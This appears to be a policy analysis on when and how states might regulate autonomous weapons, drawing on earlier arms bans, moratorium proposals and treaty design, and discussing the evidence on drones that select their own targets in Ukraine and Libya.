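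| No large-scale manipulation of the environment as a weapon (1977) | Mostly a future possibility | Has held | The ban is narrow |
| No weapons that injure with undetectable fragments (1980) | Never widely deployed | Has held | They offer no special military advantage |
| Limits on incendiary weapons near civilians (1980) | Widely used | Forces have continued to use them in populated areas | They are effective, and the rule does not ban them |

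States seem to have agreed early mostly on weapons that few of them could build or that none of them particularly wanted, which may partly explain why the early rules look impressive. Late bans have dealt with weapons that had already maimed thousands of people. Because early and late bans cover different kinds of weapon, it is hard to tell how much of the difference in their results is due to timing.

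Comparing rules for the same weapon at two dates removes some of this problem. With gas, the 1925 rule worked much better than the 1899 rule. With mines, the 1997 ban worked better than the 1980 limits, although it was also a different kind of rule. With bombing, however, the earlier date was better for reaching agreement. States accepted a ban in 1899, but several major powers refused to renew it eight years later, once aviation had improved. These comparisons suggest that states agree more readily to early rules, while later rules may hold better because states have seen the weapon used, though by then people have already suffered from it.

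Some weapons also fall out of use without a rule. In the 1970s governments tried and failed to ban flechettes, small metal darts that a shell scatters in large numbers. The United States had phased them out by the 1980s anyway, and Watts thinks better cluster munitions had probably replaced them. If the ban had passed, people would now cite flechettes as proof that bans work.

How successful a treaty looks also depends on when it is judged. The ban on gas looked like a complete failure in 1918 and a remarkable success in 1945. Syria later used gas both before and after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. The mine treaty seemed secure until several members decided to leave in 2025. Percy and Renic are right that judging a treaty at a single moment can mislead. But a rule that might start to work in the 2090s offers little reassurance to a government that has to decide about autonomous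 weapons this year.

Supporters of early action rely on the laser ban more than any other precedent, but states may have banned blinding lasers because they did not much want them. Percy and Renic themselves say that states shared the view that the lasers had limited battlefield value. The protocol also let armies keep lasers for aiming, measuring distance and temporarily dazzling people, which takes a soldier out of the fight for as long as he cannot see.

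Still, Scharre and Lamberth think that the lasers would have had some military value and that many armed forces could have built them. Companies were advertising them, and the Pentagon had a research programme, which it cancelled. Low military value and early timing may also have worked together. Nobody had yet trained units to use the lasers or designed tactics around them, which is partly why giving them up seemed a small loss.

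The blinding laser case does not show that states will give up in advance a weapon they expect to be decisive. Of Percy and Renic's three cases, only bombing involved a weapon that major powers came to expect to be decisive, and the early rules on it failed. Autonomous weapons as a whole look more like aircraft in 1907 than lasers in 1995. Weapons that search for people might be closer to the lasers if a drone with a person in the loop can do nearly the same job, as a dazzling laser can replace a blinding one. But such a drone fails wherever jamming cuts the pilot's link, so the comparison weakens as jamming spreads.

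## Imminence, moratoria and expiry dates as ways to time a rule

The earlier treaties suggest that states agree more readily to rules set before a weapon is fielded but may comply better with rules set afterward. Several proposals are meant to secure some of both advantages. States could wait until a weapon is nearly ready and then set rules quickly. They could also suspend work on it while they negotiate, or adopt a rule that lapses or comes up for review after a fixed time.

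### The viability window

Renic favours making rules before anyone uses a weapon in battle, but he thinks some early moments are much better than others. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a 2019 post on the ICRC's law blog, he argued that states are most likely to accept a ban when they expect someone to make and use a battle-ready version soon. He called the period from then until the first use in battle the "viability window".

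A foreign ministry can easily ignore a weapon that may be twenty years away, but it is harder to ignore one that a manufacturer is ready to sell to neighbouring states. Renic expected campaigners to draw on the fear of a "proliferation cascade", in which demand for the weapon suddenly grows and many states acquire it. He expected governments that already wanted a ban to push harder, and some undecided ones to join them. He thought the resulting rule would help stigmatise autonomous killing even if the United States and Russia stayed out. His model was the ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted in the same year that advertisements for such weapons appeared.

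The window is short because it closes when the weapon is first used in battle. After that, one army has a working weapon it will not want to give up, and its rivals want one too. If the window stays open for a year and a treaty takes two years to draft, drafting has to begin at least a year before the window opens, when most governments still see no hurry. Preparation therefore cannot wait until a weapon is nearly ready. Renic wanted campaigners and technical experts to use the time beforehand to work out which kinds of autonomy are incompatible with the laws of war and when those kinds might be ready.

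Imminence can also work against a ban, because a government that sees a decisive weapon coming has more reason to get it first as well as to want it banned. Altmann and Sauer expect states to speed up their own programmes once a clear military advantage seems close. Renic accepts that the military benefits of autonomous weapons may be too great for any sense of urgency to overcome.

It is also hard to know when support for a ban will peak. Renic asked whether this would happen when manufacturers offered the weapons for sale or only when their use in battle seemed near, and when each point would come. He expected no definitive answers. Advertisements, army orders and successful trials could offer clues, but manufacturers exaggerate and armies keep trials secret.

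Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a weapon has been fielded, even after the event. In 2023 the Ukrainian drone company Saker claimed that it had fielded a fully autonomous drone, the Saker Scout, and that the drone had carried out small-scale attacks. Scharre notes in *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*, a 2024 article in Foreign Affairs, that nobody had independently verified this. If the claim was true, it was already too late to set a rule before that kind of drone was fielded when the public heard of it, but if the company was exaggerating, there may still have been time.

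People have also been saying for more than a decade that the right moment is now. In 2013 a United Nations expert wrote that the world might never have a better one. Brazil's delegate spoke of a "narrow historical window of opportunity" at the Geneva talks in 2019, and Scharre wrote in 2024 that the window was "closing fast". By 2025 Percy and Renic thought the campaign for a pre-emptive ban appeared to have failed. Any of these judgements may have been reasonable at the time, but together they suggest that a sense of urgency is a poor guide to the right time to set a rule.

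Imminence is harder to judge when autonomy can arrive by software update. Scharre considers it a small technical step to build weapons that find and select targets on their own. If so, an army with guided drones is always fairly close to having such weapons, and there may be no event to alert other governments. An army could update its drones overnight without telling anyone, whereas the makers of blinding lasers had to build a new device and find customers for it.

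Readiness also depends on the task. Software that can reliably find a warship on the open sea may be years away from distinguishing a soldier with a rifle from a farmer with a spade. Each use would then have its own window. This makes Renic's idea more practical, since governments could ask whether a particular use is near without deciding when autonomous weapons as a whole are ready.

### Heyns's call for national moratoria

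A moratorium avoids the need to identify the right moment for a rule, because states stop first and negotiate afterwards. Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, proposed this as a United Nations special rapporteur, an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2013) asked the council to call on all states to declare national moratoria on what he termed lethal autonomous robotics.

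Heyns's moratoria would have covered at least testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use. This list omits research and development, although Heyns mentions them elsewhere in the report among the activities that arms treaties can restrict. The ban that Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic wanted would also have covered development. Under Heyns's minimum terms, engineers could have kept writing targeting software but could not have tested it in a weapon.

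The suspension was to last until states had agreed on an international framework for the future of the weapons. Heyns did not say that the framework had to be a treaty, so a non-binding agreement might have been enough to end the suspension. He wanted a panel of experts in law, robotics, military operations, ethics and other fields to propose a framework and publish its report within a year. He probably did not expect the suspension to last for decades.

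Heyns justified the pause with both halves of the Collingridge dilemma. He was not reassured when governments able to build such robots said they did not currently envisage using them, because armed forces had also used aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance at first, and dropped that restriction once attacking from them offered an advantage. He also worried that officials who predict that autonomous weapons will dominate war will fund them, and so help make the prediction come true.

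He thought that whoever wanted to deploy the weapons should have to prove that a specific use should be allowed in particular circumstances, and that this would take "considerable proof". But his moratorium, as written, would also have suspended testing, which would have delayed some of the evidence needed to decide what should follow it. Without testing a drone, for example, it is hard to prove that it can recognise a surrendering soldier. Laboratory work and simulation might have supplied part of the evidence, and the eventual framework could have allowed supervised trials.

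Governments discussed the proposed moratorium in the Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013. According to *Report on outreach on the UN report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (Wareham, 2013), which reproduces the speeches, about two dozen states gave their views and none objected to further discussion. Sierra Leone and Cuba endorsed the moratorium. Pakistan wanted to go further and consider a ban, saying its experience with drones had shown that such technologies were almost impossible to restrict once in operation. The United Kingdom said existing law was sufficient and that it had no plans to support a ban.

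Others were willing to discuss the subject elsewhere. The European Union and the United States thought a human rights body was the wrong place for it, and France and Brazil suggested the CCW. France also declared that it neither had nor intended to acquire robotic weapons able to fire independently. This came close to a moratorium, but France did not promise to maintain its restraint or say what would end it. Russia warned that such machines could significantly undermine the international legal order, though it later became one of the main opponents of binding rules.

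The American delegate said that some existing weapons already met the report's definition, including the ship-based Aegis and land-based Patriot missile defences, which can operate autonomously under human supervision. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, had reported Heyns as saying that no country was using killer robots. But he argued in his report that a machine counts as one in practice if it decides too fast for its supervisor to override it. On that reasoning, a moratorium on use might have required navies to switch off their defences against missiles. States would have had to settle the definition first to know which weapons the moratorium covered.

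Heyns found one partial precedent in the 2012 American directive on autonomy in weapons. He called it "a form of moratorium" because it barred developing and fielding certain weapons unless officials had followed set procedures. But it was closer to a permit system, which lets a project go ahead once the right officials approve it, whereas a moratorium stops everyone until a condition is met.

The proposal quickly drew attention. *Prof Christof Heyns placed the issue of autonomous weapon systems*, a page from ICLA, a law institute at the University of Pretoria, records a House of Commons debate within a month and a European Parliament resolution. But later in 2013, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, states in the CCW agreed to an informal meeting of experts. They did not agree to stop anything in the meantime.

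### Who has to act when the period ends

Whether a temporary rule suits a government depends largely on what happens if the negotiations fail. Suppose, for example, that all states had adopted one of five arrangements in May 2013 and then negotiated as slowly as they really did.

A permanent ban adopted in 2013 would still be in force. So would a moratorium lasting until states agreed on a framework, unless someone successfully argued that the non-binding guiding principles of 2019 were a framework. A ban with a five-year expiry date would have lapsed in 2018. A framework treaty that left the details to later protocols would contain no specific limits on autonomous weapons, as is the case under the CCW. A ban with a review every five years would have come through two reviews and would still apply.

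| Arrangement | If governments agree on nothing more | Who has to act to change that |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | The ban continues | A state that wants the weapon must get the treaty amended, or leave it |
| Moratorium until states agree on a framework | The suspension continues | A state that wants the weapon must help negotiate the framework, or end its own moratorium |
| Ban with an expiry date | The ban lapses | States that want restraint must secure a renewal |
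| Framework treaty with later protocols | No specific limits apply | States that want restraint must win agreement on each protocol |
| Rule with scheduled review | The rule continues | Anyone who wants it stricter or looser must win agreement on a change |

When states decide by consensus, the outcome that applies without agreement is very likely to prevail. If ten states each have an even chance of accepting a proposal, independently of the others, all ten will accept it about once in a thousand times. At those odds, a ban will almost certainly end if all ten must agree to renew it, and remain if all ten must agree to lift it. Even if each state is 90 per cent likely to support renewal, all ten will do so only 35 per cent of the time. Real governments bargain and follow one another, so the odds would be less extreme, but they would still favour the outcome that needs no agreement.

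An expiry date may seem fair to sceptics because it limits the damage if the ban is a mistake. In the earlier illustration with invented numbers, a mistaken ban lost 2 units of benefit a year, so one that lapsed after three years would lose 6. If the weapon is harmful and states always renew the ban, the ban still prevents all 90 units of harm. It is then worthwhile for anyone who puts the chance of harm above about 6 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the original ban, which took five years to amend.

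If states never renew the ban, it prevents only three years of harm, or 12 units, and the break-even probability rises to 33 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for a ban that takes 16 years to amend. An expiry date therefore makes an early rule easier to justify only if states can be trusted to renew it when they should. The 1899 balloon ban is a discouraging precedent because it had lapsed by the time aviation made it relevant.

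States can withdraw even from permanent bans. Lithuania was the first state to leave a humanitarian arms control treaty when it left the cluster munitions convention, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, and the five withdrawals from the mine treaty had all taken effect by 20 February 2026. These governments had to act publicly and defend their decisions, but they did not need other members' consent. The option to withdraw limits the harm a mistaken ban does to a country that badly needs the weapon, but it also weakens bans that are justified.

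A government can end a national moratorium even more easily, since it can reverse its own decision. Altmann and Sauer rejected the idea partly because cheating would be easy. Still, a moratorium that states kept to would change who gains from delay. In the CCW, opponents of binding rules can keep developing weapons while the talks drag on. Under Heyns's proposal, the states that wanted the weapons would be the ones in a hurry to agree on a framework. The risk is that states content with the pause would stall, and a determined one could block the framework permanently.

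A framework treaty lets states deal with each use of a weapon as it approaches, as the CCW did with lasers. This suits a technology with many viability windows. But every protocol needs its own campaign, and nothing restrains the weapon in the meantime.

Scheduled reviews have a milder weakness in that they may achieve nothing. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (A News, 2026) reports that procedural disagreements in November 2026 kept the CCW's review conference from reviewing how parties had carried out the convention. The existing protocols stayed in force, whereas a rule with an expiry date ends if its renewal fails. For governments that are unsure about the weapons but fear lasting harm, a ban with scheduled reviews therefore looks better than one with an expiry date. States that expect to gain from the weapons will prefer an expiry date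 because the ban could then lapse.

### What "before fielding" can still mean in 2026

All these arrangements work best while there are still weapons that have not been fielded. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, an advocacy paper prepared for the November 2026 review conference, says that the weapons are "already a reality" and that the question is no longer whether anyone will use them. It still calls for new rules to prevent some of them.

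The two positions are consistent because they concern different groups of weapons. The weapons that already exist include Harpy, while the ICRC's two-tier approach would prohibit only some autonomous weapons, mainly unpredictable ones and those that target people.

The ICRC also uses a fairly loose test of what counts as early. It praises the laser protocol for coming before use of the weapons became widespread, and expects risks to be far harder to contain after wide deployment. A rule can meet that test even if it comes after the weapons are first fielded. The ICRC cites the treaties on mines and cluster munitions as successes, though both came after decades of use. So its case for new rules would still hold if armies had already fielded the weapons it most wants to prevent.

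It adds that manufacturers have a practical reason to want clear rules soon, because these would spare them costly redesigns. Including an approval step from the start costs a manufacturer less than adding one after delivering ten thousand drones. This gives governments a reason to settle the rules early, but only if they expect a binding rule eventually.

Autonomous weapons as a whole have probably reached the stage Renic calls regulation in media res. The Associated Press, in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, cites activists who say that drones able to strike targets independently have appeared in select instances but have not been widely rolled out. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026), a briefing paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, describes Ukraine and Gaza as testing grounds. A rule agreed now would come after some uses, but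 it could still precede others or stop an experiment from becoming normal practice.

A government at war can still support rules. Ukraine was among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, which relayed a report by The Guardian. The evidence is modest because Ukraine could expect Russia to block the proposal, and so might never have had to follow it.

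### Thresholds that may still lie ahead

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the November conference, said two more years of work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Four possible thresholds would put the boundary between the two groups in different places.

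Autonomous weapons that target people are the most widely discussed, and both Stop Killer Robots and the ICRC want to prohibit them. The United Nations human rights office warned that, without a ban, armed groups and criminals could get them increasingly easily (A News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). It is unclear whether anyone has used such weapons yet. According to Scharre, Saker claimed that its drone decided for itself whom to kill. If that is true, they had been used on a small scale by 2023.

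The meaning of "targeting people" is also disputed. A drone that looks for lorries kills drivers, but a driver on foot would not trigger it. A drone that looks for motorcycles comes closer to targeting people, because in practice it hunts riders. Opponents of a ban can point out that existing law lets armies attack enemy soldiers, so the ban would give soldiers a new protection against one kind of weapon. Supporters answer that such a weapon would have difficulty recognising surrender.

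A weapon whose behaviour changes after activation would cross a different threshold. For example, it might keep learning during a mission and change how it identifies targets. The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would cover much of this, and the ICRC considers AI that can respond differently to the same input a particular danger. But weapons that change after activation are not exactly the same group as unpredictable weapons. A weapon with fixed software can behave unpredictably in a crowded town, and one that keeps learning may be fairly predictable if it can change only its flight path. Drafters would have to specify which kind of change matters.

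Governments disagree about whether predictability should be a legal standard. Early in 2026 some participants in the talks complained that agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability had disappeared from the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. One delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems. Armies already have reasons to avoid a weapon that changes after testers and lawyers have approved it, so they might lose little by accepting a narrow ban on self-modifying target profiles. In that respect the ban would resemble the laser ban. But outsiders would find it very hard to check whether armies were complying.

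Large swarms raise two separate fears. Scientific American's *We Cannot Cede Control of Weapons to Artificial Intelligence* mentions swarms that kill en masse, while Altmann and Sauer worry that two swarms could start a war by reacting to each other. A ban on targeting people would address much of the first danger but little of the second, since swarms can fight without targeting anyone. The size of a swarm is also a poor guide to its autonomy. A person might choose a single target for two hundred drones flying in formation, while each drone in a group of five might pick its own.

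If a treaty limited swarms to a hundred drones, an army could launch two groups of eighty and claim they were separate swarms. The ICRC's proposed limits on the scale of use set no fixed number, so commanders would have to judge how many is too many. Escalation depends less on the number of drones than on how quickly the swarms react and whether a person can stop them, so a rule on response time or a required pause before firing might address the risk of escalation better than a limit on size.

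The remaining threshold is routine use without approval, which depends on how armies use weapons they may already own. Armies crossed it long ago in missile defence, but accounts conflict on attacks against people and vehicles on land. Activists cited by the Associated Press speak of select instances, while Blanchard writes that autonomous weapons are causing daily battlefield casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine. The difference may come partly from what each counts as autonomous, because including drones with terminal guidance would add many cases.

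A news report points out that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in individual attacks. An army could therefore move from occasional to routine use of autonomous weapons without other governments noticing. States negotiating a rule that a person must approve every attack on people might not know whether they were acting before that shift or well after it.

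## How the move away from human approval is measured

The most direct measure of armies' move away from human approval would be the share of attacks that no person approved. Armies have little reason to publish that figure, and some may not record it. Outsiders therefore rely on weapons' performance in trials, the number of weapon types, government spending, deliveries and a handful of reported attacks. Most of these numbers can grow quickly while a person still approves every attack. They can also stay flat while approval disappears, because an army can remove the approval step by changing the software on drones it already owns.

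### What the weapons can do

Target-recognition software on Ukrainian drones used to work from about 300 metres away. Its range has since grown to an average of 1 kilometre in combat and up to 2 kilometres in optimal conditions, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report by the American research institute CSIS.

A longer range makes the drone more useful, but it puts more time between the pilot's decision and the explosion. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 300 metres in 11 seconds, 1 kilometre in 36 seconds and 2 kilometres in 72 seconds. Suppose the pilot approves an attack on a lorry as the drone locks on, and jamming then cuts the link. Bystanders could wander into the blast area during the next 11 seconds at the shortest range, or 72 seconds at the longest, and no one could call off the attack. A count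 of approved attacks would not show this difference, because the pilot approved the attack in each case.

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a drone flight that its reporter watched outside Kyiv. The drone carried the TFL-1, a guidance module made by the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law. The pilot steered it, selected a moving car as the target, and let go of the control stick when a red flash showed that the drone had locked on. The drone then flew to the car by itself. Ukraine's defence ministry ran its own tests in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls.

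Such tests measure whether a drone can hit a target that a pilot has chosen. They don't show much about how well it would choose its own targets in a street full of parked cars and people. But Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, gives some support to Scharre's view that self-targeting is a small technical step. He told NPR that the same simple image-recognition tools can help a drone navigate, choose a target or fly towards one.

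An army might also use a self-targeting weapon long before it is good at telling targets apart. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for a ban, argues in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that a weapon that works 80 per cent of the time is perfectly adequate by military standards, since an army worried about failures could send three. If the failures are independent, at least one of the three will succeed 99 per cent of the time. But if each weapon also has a 5 per cent chance of attacking something it should not, sending three raises the chance of at least one such attack to 14 per cent. A trial that records only hits on the intended target would make the three weapons look almost perfect.

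### Counting types of weapon

Another approach is to list weapons with autonomous functions and track how the list grows. The political scientist Heather Roff began building a database of semi-autonomous weapons in 2015, starting with systems from the five countries that export and import the most arms, according to Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable*. Those countries were a sensible place to start, but a database limited to them would leave out a cheap drone from a small manufacturer elsewhere.

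SIPRI, which bases its work on open sources, published the results of a year-long survey in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017). It wanted to give diplomats and campaigners a sense of the "speed and trajectory" of progress, with concrete examples of where autonomy might start to raise legal and ethical concerns. At that time, people still flew most armed drones remotely, supported by teams of sensor operators and analysts, according to Defence Procurement International's *Autonomous Decision-Making*, for which Boulanin was interviewed.

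A 2017 survey can describe how autonomy developed up to that year, but measuring the pace since then would take a second survey with the same definitions. SIPRI's related studies from 2020 to 2025 covered human control, legal limits, responsibility and policy. They are useful for drafting rules but not for counting weapons.

Two campaigning organisations studied arms manufacturers instead. *Slippery Slope* (2021), by the Dutch peace group PAX, found that many more countries and companies were working on relevant technologies than ten years earlier. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022), by Stop Killer Robots, found that producers from China, Russia, Turkey and Eastern Europe had joined the earlier leaders in the United States, Western Europe, South Korea and Israel. It also found that nearly every country with a substantial arms industry was adding autonomous functions to its weapons.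 These findings are good evidence that the technology has spread, but "autonomous functions" include navigation and take-off, so a company can be counted without making anything that chooses a target.

The most detailed list, Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (2023), covers only loitering munitions. It records the technical details, development history and autonomous functions of 24 of them, based on open sources including manufacturers' brochures and defence ministry factsheets. Such material is often the only public information, but it comes from people trying to sell the weapon or justify buying it. They may call it autonomous to impress a customer or stress the operator's role to reassure a parliament.

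Readers have drawn very different conclusions from this research. According to a summary by Royal Holloway, Watts's university, the report published with the catalogue argues that in most existing loitering munitions a person still authorises strikes on targets the system has designated. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) cites the same report but states that loitering munitions typically need no human control after launch. It adds that at least 14 models have specifications suggesting they could follow or attack individual people autonomously. The accounts probably differ partly because crews do not always use everything a weapon can do. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether anyone has used the autonomous modes in operations.

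They also write that the number of loitering munitions has "rapidly expanded", to at least 24 models in 16 countries. The expansion may well be real, but the catalogue describes its 24 weapons as a global sample. A sample's size depends on how many weapons the researchers chose to include, so it cannot show how quickly the total is growing.

The choice of label affects the count too. Drone Wars UK's *Small drones, big problem* reviews the Bode and Watts report together with a study by Dan Gettinger that calls such weapons "one-way attack drones". Gettinger's label covers a drone that flies to fixed coordinates and explodes, even if it doesn't search for a target. Every list of types also counts a weapon once, whether there are ten copies of it or a hundred thousand.

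By 2023 armies had used loitering munitions in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh, Syria and Ukraine, as Bode and Watts (2023) point out on the ICRC's law blog. This list of wars does not show how often an operator approved the target.

### Budgets and deliveries

In May 2026 Senator Joni Ernst told a Senate hearing that the Pentagon wanted to raise funding for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million in fiscal year 2026 to $55 billion in 2027, according to The Cipher Brief. That is about 244 times as much. Ernst added that the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions faster than it had anticipated in its directive on such weapons.

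The request is strong evidence of what the Pentagon wants to buy, but much weaker evidence of a move away from human approval. Congress can cut the request. The group's task is to develop, test and field large numbers of uncrewed systems and drones, so the money could go to remotely piloted drones as easily as to drones that find their own targets. A budget line can also grow because officials move existing programmes into it. When Ernst asked Under Secretary Emil Michael whether the rules were keeping up, his examples of autonomy were a system for finding mines in the Strait of Hormuz and a space-based interceptor for shooting down missiles, neither of which would attack people on the ground.

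Spending figures can also fail to show a real change, because the equipment is cheap. The Fourth Law sells its module from $150, according to Hindustan Times, so fitting it to 100,000 drones would cost about $15 million, or 0.03 per cent of the American request. If the army later installed software that let those drones choose their own targets, the cost might not show up in its budget. The US Air Force wants more than 150 uncrewed jets at about $30 million each, or at least $4.5 billion in total. Yet that programme aims to leave the final decision to use force with people, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026).

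Deliveries are a closer measure of what soldiers actually have. In 2024 a Ukrainian deputy defence minister said that the armed forces were buying and receiving several dozen Ukrainian-made AI systems. By October 2026 dozens of Ukrainian units were using The Fourth Law's drone, NPR reported. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reported that Russian developers presented and tested the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on its target, in June 2024 and announced serial production in May 2025. If the announcement was accurate, the drone went from its first public test to serial production in eleven months.

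These deliveries mostly concern terminal guidance, as does an increase that Ukraine's defence ministry reported in September 2026. The ministry said that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, and that a person decides when to use the technology. Without a starting figure, tenfold could mean from 50 to 500 or from 5,000 to 50,000, but the increase does show an army getting used to letting software finish an attack.

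### What the reported attacks establish

The most important evidence is an attack in which software chose the target. Several people say this has happened, but how much to trust each claim depends on whether it rests on a manufacturer's boast, a government's statement or independently checked evidence.

| Reported use | Maker's claim | Official statement | Independent confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
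| Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020 | Vague about use of autonomous modes | A United Nations panel reported attacks | None that the drones chose their targets |
| Saker Scout in Ukraine, by 2023 | Small-scale autonomous attacks | None cited | None |
| Ten drones near Chasiv Yar, 2024 | They killed soldiers without human oversight | Kyiv has not confirmed it | None |
| Shahed MS001, Russia | None cited | A Ukrainian general says it selects targets | None |
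| Molniya drones in Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | None cited | Ukrainian officials say a drone chose what to hit | Partial, covering the hardware |

The best-known case is from Libya. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that retreating members of one faction had been "hunted down and remotely engaged", and named the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone. Russell, who quotes these words in Issues in Science and Technology, says the drones did this autonomously, but the quoted words would be equally accurate if a pilot had been picking out vehicles on a video feed. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the Kargu-2 as able to identify and target particular people by facial recognition. That would establish what the drone could do, and the panel's account is good evidence that it was in Libya, but neither shows whether it was operating autonomously when it attacked.

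The report from Chasiv Yar, a town in eastern Ukraine, is more specific but has less evidence to support it. The drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy claims that in about mid-2024 a swarm of ten drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers. His account became public only in June 2026. Gerald Mako, who analysed it for Small Wars Journal, thinks Ukraine is unlikely to confirm it, since its official position is that it fields no weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement. If Kokhanovskyy is right, anyone measuring the pace of change in 2025 would have left out this attack.

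Mako also explains why such events are hard to check. A drone with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video. This biases the record, because the attacks with the least human involvement are the least likely to leave proof.

Officials on each side have an interest in what they disclose about the other. The Ukrainian general Vladyslav Klochkov said that Russia's Shahed MS001 identifies targets and selects the most valuable one without outside commands, according to Tom's Hardware. Ukrainian military intelligence made a more careful claim. It took apart an upgraded Shahed-type drone and found an Nvidia computer, which it believed made target recognition possible, UNITED24 Media reported. The computer might also be there to help the drone navigate or steer during the last part of its flight.

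The Zaporizhzhia case rests on more physical evidence than the others. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men near a petrol station. Andrew Kramer investigated the attack for The New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). According to Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and the forensic team, operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where it selected its target, most likely the propane tanks it had learned to recognise.

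The Ukrainians first suspected this because the drones had no antennas. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by the Russian exile news site, adds that about six drones flew together and none transmitted radio signals. This is good evidence that nobody was steering, but not that software chose a target, since a drone flying to programmed coordinates needs no antenna either. The camera and stored terrain images are also ambiguous evidence, because the drone used them to navigate.

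The case therefore depends on the code. Ukrainian officials said the drone's computer was not encrypted, so their experts could read which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack. The reporters photographed computers inside two other drones that had stayed intact. Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its Jetson Orin model but could not say what software had been running on it. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. An independent laboratory with access to that drone's memory could settle much of this.

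What the drone decided is also debatable. If people chose the petrol station, someone could argue that they chose the target, just as the chair of the Geneva talks would say that a crew chooses the target when it picks out a particular enemy formation. But the drone probably made the choice, because its operators did not know which object it would hit. Hindustan Times presents a clearer case, reporting that the operators sent the drone to an area without designating a target. The drone missed, hit a wall and exploded near people it had not selected. The case is therefore relevant to autonomous choice of objects in a city and the danger to anyone nearby, but it is not an example of software deciding whom to kill.

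Some of this uncertainty disappeared as the story spread. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, had told Kramer that it would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system causing civilian deaths. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported this as what experts believed. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, calls it one of the first "confirmed" cases of its kind and says the drone selected and struck the petrol station. By Kramer's account, people selected the station and the drone struck a wall. A researcher who counted entries in such a database would be measuring news coverage, along with errors introduced by the entries themselves.

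### Whether wide use has begun

Press reports in November 2026 relied on activists for the claim that self-targeting drones had appeared only in select instances, with no widespread rollout. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), for example, cites no inquiry of its own. Activists usually have reason to stress how common the weapons already are, so their restraint makes the claim more credible, but only somewhat, because they also have reason to say there is still time to act.

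Blanchard writes of daily casualties in Ukraine but gives no figures and does not name the weapons. His own definition would exclude a drone whose pilot has picked the target.

The evidence from the front fits the activists' account better. Meduza reported in August 2026 that both armies had used machine vision at scale only after an operator had chosen the target. It is very plausible that drones with terminal guidance cause casualties every day. Nobody has published evidence of daily casualties from drones that find their own targets, though for the reasons Mako gives, that evidence could be missing even if such attacks were common.

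"Select instances" can also mean a lot of activity. Ukraine says Russia had been testing self-targeting drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and the drones came in waves. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former Ukrainian defence minister, said Ukraine was testing systems in Crimea that choose their own targets. No deaths from the Crimea tests had been reported by August.

### How the forecasts turned out

Human Rights Watch reported in 2012 that many experts expected fully autonomous weapons within 20 to 30 years (2032 to 2042). By 2015 this estimate had become common in arms control circles, but Russell recalls in Issues in Science and Technology that his colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops". Britain's defence ministry thought some degree of autonomy was probably already achievable in some scenarios.

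In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The letter said that deploying autonomous weapons was practically, if not legally, feasible "within years, not decades", as Popular Science reported. According to Russell, 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 other people signed it.

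When Russell spoke at the Geneva talks in November 2017, the Russian ambassador angrily told him that autonomous weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Less than nine years later, according to Ukrainian investigators, a Russian drone selected its own target in Zaporizhzhia.

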